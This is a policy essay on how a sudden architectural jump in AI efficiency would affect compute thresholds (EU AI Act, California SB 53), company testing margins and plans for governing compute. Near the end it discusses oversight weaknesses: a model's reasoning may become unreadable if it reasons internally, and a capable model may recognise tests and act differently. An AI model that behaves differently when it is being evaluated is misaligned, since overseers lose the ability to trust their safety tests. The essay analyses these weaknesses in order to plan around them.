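A new method has to compete with everything else developers are improving. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress is tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold, counting both better algorithms and better data. Estimates in the underlying studies range much more widely, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Many of them come from fitting a line through a handful of models that reached the same score with less and less compute, and one such line implied a 30,000-fold gain in a year. A simpler comparison gives two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with the same amount of training compute.

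*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, gives a higher figure. The study tracked the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each level of ability. That compute fell 60-fold a year in a weighted average of the trends, with weights chosen by judgement, and 16-fold a year in the median trend. The forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with a range from 2 to 200.

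These figures measure how fast it gets cheaper to match what someone has already done. Developers who follow can learn from a leader's model, so catching up is probably faster than progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues' older estimate of threefold a year left out post-training.

The next table converts a one-off saving in compute into years of progress at each rate:

| Saving from the new method | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year | At 60 times a year |
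|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 77 times (the Transformer at 2017 compute) | 4 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 million times | 12.6 years | 6 years | 3.4 years |

At Epoch AI's rate, even a millionfold saving in compute falls short of the ten-year threshold. Byrnes's proposed method might still pass it, because if language models can never reach AGI, no amount of compute would let them match the method, and the saving would have no upper limit.

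Much of the trend may come from data. Tenfold progress a year would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, although the two networks are fairly similar. Over that time, developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and specially written text, and they have also trained small models on the outputs of larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example of such a small model, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed 3% of its training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both matter, but is not sure that together they account for the whole trend.

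Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and better use of the chips for 2.5. By his estimates, the gains excluding hardware come to a hundredfold over seven years, or just under twofold a year, and the gain from learning algorithms alone is about 26% a year. Patel and Han also found a larger gain from data than from model design in their experiments.

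How significant a 77-fold saving looks therefore depends heavily on the trend it is compared with. It equals less than two years of software progress at tenfold a year, but about 17 years of improvements to the core algorithm alone at 30% a year. Network designers could reasonably call it an enormous leap, while people who use the models might see it as a good year or two of progress.

### Computing clusters that already exist

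ChatGPT came out five years after the Transformer was published, and Alexander points out that developers spent most of that time building up to larger training runs. The clusters they now have are an overhang, a stock of resources that a new method could use immediately.

Training Grok 4 in 2025 took roughly 1,700 times as much compute as training GPT-3 in 2020. If the Grok 4 run lasted three months, the same cluster could complete a run of GPT-3's size in about 80 minutes. A lab with a promising design could go from a small test to a very large model in a few steps.

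An overhang matters most when a gain grows with compute. If a new method's advantage over the Transformer grew as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, its compute saving would be 18 times larger at Grok 4's size than at GPT-3's. That is another 15 months of progress at tenfold a year, and it could arrive within a single training run.

But the clusters suit networks that mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Capsule networks ran badly on such hardware, and a design based on the brain might too. The clusters are also busy with current products and models, so a laboratory would have to risk a large part of its compute on an unproven design. Reasoning training took about three years from idea to wide use, and a good design that fits existing chips might take one or two.

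AI Impacts considered the related argument that developers could copy a new AI system onto huge numbers of computers overnight. It replied that people can copy any software, and each copy usually replaces a slightly worse program. An overhang can therefore make a jump larger but can't cause one.

### Architecture search by AI agents

AI agents could look for better designs by proposing changes to a network, writing the code and running the tests. Small tests take little compute. The compute that trained Grok 4 would be enough for about four million runs that each train a one-billion-weight network on 20 billion tokens.

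Most proposed changes don't help, so a large search will produce many false positives. Suppose agents test 1,000 changes, of which 20 work, and 5% of the others pass by chance. They would find 20 real improvements and 49 false ones. Retesting all 69 with fresh runs would leave only two or three false ones. Human researchers often skip this step because it is tedious and expensive, but agents could do it routinely.

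Small tests are a poor way to find gains that appear only at scale. The compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough for about 1,700 runs the size of GPT-3, but only ten runs at a tenth of Grok 4's size. Adding more agents does not add compute, so the search would still be limited at large scale, where a Transformer-like gain would be easiest to see.

Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to the idea that AI research could speed itself up. A simple version of the argument starts from this relationship:

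software efficiency ∝ (accumulated research)ʳ

If better software also makes AI researchers proportionally more numerous or more capable, the pace of progress depends on r. When r is 1.4, each doubling of accumulated research takes 24% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% more time, and the acceleration fades. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

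Many of those estimates assume that software improves threefold a year, and a faster rate would raise them. But if much past progress came from using more compute with a few methods whose benefits depend on scale, extra research alone would achieve less. Epoch AI does not know which effect is larger.

Faster research would also make it harder for any single design to stand out. If agents raised software progress from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, a 77-fold saving like the Transformer's would equal about 11 months of progress.

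## What AI alignment and governance plans should allow for

In October 1949, weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. They advised against it, partly because nobody had a workable design. By 1951 a workable design existed, and the advice changed. Plans for AI can depend on technical facts in the same way. For example, a plan may rely on dangerous models needing a great deal of training compute, or on their writing out their reasoning in words.

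### Advice that depended on a missing design

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, reported that theory could not settle whether a hydrogen bomb would work without building and testing one. It still thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Nine days earlier, Oppenheimer had written to a fellow member that the bomb was still "a weapon of unknown design, cost, deliverability and military value".

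Feasibility was only part of the case against the weapon. Six members signed a statement that its danger to mankind far outweighed any military advantage, and two others called it wrong on ethical grounds.

President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950. By Oppenheimer's account in *Oppenheimer Replies* (1954), new calculations first made the committee much more pessimistic, and then "brilliant inventions" opened a very promising route. In late spring 1951 he gathered the people responsible in Princeton to decide what to do next. At his 1954 security hearing (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002), he called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and said the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He was defending his loyalty, so he had a reason to stress the technical grounds for his doubts, but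 his 1949 letter expresses the same doubts.

The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, so the five-year forecast was sound. Nobody could have predicted when the missing idea would come. Once it did, the technical objection disappeared, and the moral objections had no force because there was no agreement with the Soviet Union. The two members who objected on ethical grounds had proposed an international pledge, which they thought could work without inspectors because a test by another country would probably be detectable.

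AI planners can prepare better by writing down which technical facts their plans rely on and what they will do if one of them changes. Allowing for a sudden jump in capabilities means leaving a margin in thresholds, testing what models can do as well as counting their compute, watching for early signs of a jump, and having enough time and staff to respond.

### Compute thresholds at the end of 2026

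The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including safety assessments and steps to reduce the risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). SB 53 requires developers to report safety incidents and the largest developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

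| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Route for a model below the threshold | The Commission can classify it by its capabilities | None |
| Limit by size of company | None | Heavier duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The state legislature |

The EU law would handle a jump better. It lets the Commission classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it requires the Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms make that necessary. Developers can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The law may also cover models that a company keeps for its own use, according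 to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). That matters because a new design will probably run inside a laboratory first.

An early version of *California SB 53* (2025) would have let the attorney general change which developers it covered. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an amendment replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature recommending changes. The final law states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require new legislation. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. In November 2026 California's governor announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

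The EU has not yet used its power to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), who writes for the regulatory news service MLex, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to a change. France and Germany had earlier pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to MLex.

A single compute threshold cannot be used for long both to pick out the few most advanced models and to cover every model above a fixed level of ability. Raising the threshold makes sense for the first aim, because developers use more compute every year. The second aim requires lowering it, because software progress keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

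### A thirtyfold gain in efficiency

Suppose a laboratory finds a method that needs 30 times less compute than today's. A model that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP to train now takes:

10²⁵ ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 × 10²³

The EU would still treat this as a general-purpose model, because its guidelines set the threshold for that category at 10²³ FLOP, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The developer would have to document the model, but the EU would no longer presume that it poses systemic risk. Matching the capability of a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the Californian threshold and the European threshold for systemic risk.

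Ordinary software progress produces the same result more slowly. At a rate of r times a year, it takes this long:

years = log 30 ÷ log r

| Software progress per year | Time to a thirtyfold saving |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.1 years |
| 10 times | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.2 years |
| 60 times | 10 months |

The lowest rate is Ho and colleagues' older estimate, and the two highest are MIRI's estimates for catching up. A regulator would therefore have to deal with a thirtyfold saving within about three years even without a jump, and a jump would remove that lead time.

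A margin can allow for both. Let D be the compute at which today's methods would produce a model that worries the regulator, T the number of years between reviews of the threshold, and J the size of jump to allow for:

threshold = D ÷ (rᵀ × J)

If D is 10²⁶ FLOP and software progress is tenfold a year, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Allowance for a jump | Review every year | Review every six months |
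|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

More frequent reviews make up for steady progress with little added burden, but allowing for a jump adds far more. A threshold of 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020, would cover a very large number of harmless models. A compute threshold low enough to remain effective after a jump is probably too low to be useful by itself.

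Rules based on company size leave another gap. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A start-up that found the thirtyfold method could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and still face only the lighter duties.

### Compute spent on answers

Training thresholds do not count the compute that a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning training made this a practical problem because, by Epoch AI's estimates, it improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, while adding less than 20% to total training compute.

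If a model has already used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, reasoning training adds at most 1.6 × 10²⁴, for a total of at most 9.6 × 10²⁴, which is still below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. On tests that reward reasoning, the model might then perform like one with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, eight times the threshold.

A single answer takes very little compute compared with training. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes, so an answer of a million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one fifty-millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. After release, a customer can pay for much longer answers without changing the training total.

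A separate limit on run-time compute would be hard to design, because a large total usually means many customers rather than a lot of compute per task. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that if dangerous uses need a great deal of run-time compute, they may be possible only in large data centres that governments could already be monitoring. Such monitoring would not help if a few chips were enough. A simpler remedy is to test each model with as much run-time compute as a determined user could buy, and to repeat the tests when that amount rises.

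### Testing intervals and safety margins

AI companies' own frameworks have accounted for better methods more directly by counting effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from those methods, so a method that is thirty times as efficient counts as thirty times as much compute.

The first versions of three AI companies' frameworks set intervals for testing. OpenAI's, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Anthropic's, from September 2023, required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold margin, so that the tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. All three companies have since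 revised their frameworks, so these figures illustrate the method rather than current commitments.

A thirtyfold jump in effective compute would exceed a margin of this size. If the tests raise an alarm at an effective compute of 1, the dangerous level is 6. A company with a model just below 1 might next train one with four times the effective compute. That model would come out just below 4, and the tests would raise the alarm in time. If the company instead used the new method with the same raw compute as its current model, the next model would come out at almost 30, so it would already be at almost five times the dangerous level when anyone tested the finished model.

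The company can avoid this by testing during training. In a 90-day run with the new method, the model should reach the alarm level on about day 3 and the dangerous level on about day 18, so a test at the end of the first week would detect the alarm level before the model becomes dangerous. These dates are rough, because a partly trained large network behaves differently from a finished small one, and they assume a gain of about thirtyfold. If the gain grows with scale, as the Transformer's did, the company will underestimate it from small experiments and test too late. The company would not need to estimate the gain if it tested at fixed dates in the first run of any new design.

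### Noticing a jump and responding in time

A major advantage of using compute as a trigger is that developers know how much they will use before training starts. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen while they are still planning the training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Nobody can measure a model's abilities that early. Capability tests give regulators less warning but measure what they care about, which is a good reason to use both tests and compute thresholds.

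The Commission has also discussed asking developers to forecast when their models will exceed the highest level of risk that any of them has reached. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* adds that the Commission may combine the forecasts across companies. These forecasts will mostly extend existing trends, so they are more useful for anticipating steady progress than jumps.

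*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) recommends concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. It also argues that yearly assessments could be too slow and that monitoring should be able to detect sudden breaks in a trend.

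Steady progress may soon reach the first trigger. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that leading models can finish would grow from about one week to two by spring 2027. Reaching the trigger would therefore not show that a jump had occurred, but it would still be a good reason to review a plan.

To detect a jump, someone has to compare each new model with the trend. METR's task-length estimates for single models are uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, which equals 3.6 months of progress, so measurement error would hide a jump of that size. A jump equal to a year of progress would multiply the task length by about ten and would be hard to miss.

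Developers will usually be the first to know about a method whose advantage is large or grows with size, so regulators could ask them to report such methods. Sarma and colleagues expect competition and the fear of regulation to make companies reluctant to share a related measure, how far AI automates their own research. They suggest that the industry or the government coordinate the sharing.

There may be little time to respond. DeepSeek had a model comparable to o1 within about four months. If the Commission changes its threshold, the European Parliament and member states have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Classifying individual models by their abilities would probably be quicker, but it requires people to test them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission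 can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but it first has to know that something is wrong.

### Could governments lose control of compute?

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argues that governments could lose the ability to stop dangerous AI development even if they later decide to. The plan Barnett wants to keep possible would ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, and have countries check one another's compliance. It would work only if dangerous models need large clusters and models trained below the limit are safe.

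As better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train dangerous models, governments have to lower the limit on training compute and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Eventually an ordinary graphics card might be enough, and monitoring would no longer be practical.

A rough calculation shows how long it might take before a year of training on one gaming card could match a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A good card does around 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a third of that speed, it would do about 10²¹ operations in a year, ten thousand times fewer than that run. Software progress would close the gap in 8.4 years if it cut the operations needed threefold a year, in four years at tenfold, and in a little over two at sixtyfold. A single thirtyfold cut would shorten the wait by between ten months and three years, depending on the yearly rate. Nobody knows whether progress can continue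 that far, or whether a network small enough to train on such a card could do what a model trained with 10²⁵ operations does.

Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few months would need limits on research as well as on training. The research limits would cover work that makes AI more capable in general or lets people train one model across many small clusters. Governments could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a country would find it hard to recruit many of them in secret.

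Barnett also lists the weaknesses of this idea. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part. Governments that will not open military data centres to inspectors may not open secret research programmes either. Watching human researchers achieves little if AI systems can do the research themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI already contributes a great deal to research.

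Earlier inventions give further reasons to doubt that a research ban would work. A list of leading coding theorists would have left out the inventors of turbo codes. A ban on new research would also leave old publications available, and both backpropagation and Gallager's codes were neglected for years after they were published. The Transformer paper was about translation, so a rule against work on general-purpose AI might well have allowed it. Even a successful ban could make a later jump in capability larger, because chips would keep accumulating while research was stopped.

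These objections are strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a temporary one. A limit that misses some research can still delay large laboratories, which have the compute to quickly turn a new idea into a powerful system. Barnett's more modest proposals do not depend on policing ideas. They include tracking AI chips, keeping chip manufacturing in a few places, developing ways to check what the chips are used for, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and starting talks between the United States and China. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and treats this as a reason to act early, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to say how much sacrifice is justified.

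### Safety methods that depend on the Transformer

A new design could also weaken the methods developers use to check whether a model is safe. Some of these methods work on any model, but others depend on how current models are built.

| Method | What it needs | After a change of design |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | A model that does its long calculations in words | Could stop working |
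| Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal numbers | Tools fitted to a particular network | Some carry over, after refitting |
| Training on human preferences | Answers that people can judge, and a way to adjust the weights | Carries over |
| Tests of behaviour | Questions and answers | Carries over, but needs harder tests |
| Limits on what a model can access | Control over the computers it runs on | Carries over, but may need to be stricter |

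Written reasoning is useful for safety because the Transformer's limited number of layers forces long calculations into the text, where people or other programs can read them. The text is already an imperfect record, since it can omit things that influenced the model's answer.

A design that repeats its layers internally loosens the limit on how many steps a model can take without writing. A network that runs its 60 layers ten times before each token can take 600 sequential steps before writing it. Mobius, which already repeats some of its layers, writes much shorter reasoning than the model it was converted from. Much of what disappeared was repetition, so the shorter text may be just as informative. Pathway's small model reasons in internal numbers, which would leave a reader with little to check.

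Interpretability tools probably carry over to new architectures better than written reasoning does, because any neural network has internal numbers to examine. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested several tools on Mamba and another recurrent design. Most of the tools, which were made for Transformers, still worked, including one that steers a model's output by adding to its internal numbers. But tools that explain what individual attention layers do have no direct use in a network without attention. Researchers also need time to understand a new design. Anthropic published an influential mathematical account of how attention layers work together in December 2021, four and a half years after the Transformer appeared. If a new design spread within a year or two, developers might use it widely before anyone understood it that well.

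Training on human preferences needs only a network that backpropagation can adjust, but it may work less well on a much more capable model, since people find it harder to judge answers they do not understand. Behavioural tests have a similar weakness, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently.

Laboratories could depend less on one design by testing their safety tools on Mamba, Mobius and similar models now, while those models are weaker than the best Transformers. They could also agree not to release models whose reasoning nobody can read until another check works as well as reading it. That promise is easy to make while the alternative designs offer savings of around 1.6-fold, but it would be much harder to keep if unreadable reasoning came with a thirtyfold saving, as the physicists found when a better design appeared in 1951.

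### The cost of preparing for nothing

The chance of an advance on the Transformer's scale within three years is perhaps 14% to 25%, so plans that allow for one in that period will probably not need to. How much an unneeded precaution matters depends on what the precaution is.

Many preparations would be useful even without a single architectural breakthrough. Steady progress will probably bring a thirtyfold saving within three years, so capability tests, frequent reviews and trained staff would at worst be in place early. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that in military planning, preparing for a difficult case often produces tools that also help in easier ones. They add that governments prepare for an attack like that of 11 September 2001 even if they think it unlikely. This comparison is weaker for AI, because planners can picture such an attack much better than they can picture an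 AI breakthrough.

Other preparations have serious drawbacks if no jump comes. A very low compute threshold would burden many small developers for years, and limits on research would delay useful discoveries along with dangerous ones. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's SB 53, describes the general problem as an evidence dilemma, in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this by making companies disclose how they manage risks, so that later rules can draw on better evidence.

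The same approach works for jumps, with a small response to the first sign and a larger one only after confirmation. Suppose a regulator tests 20 new models a year, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a jump by accident. The regulator should expect one false alarm a year. If it retests every suspicious model on a separate set of tasks with the same error rate, false alarms should fall to about one in 20 years. The two sets have to be really different, because a shared mistake, such as an error in how researchers timed the human workers, could distort both results. The retest might take a few weeks, and the developer could delay the release until then.
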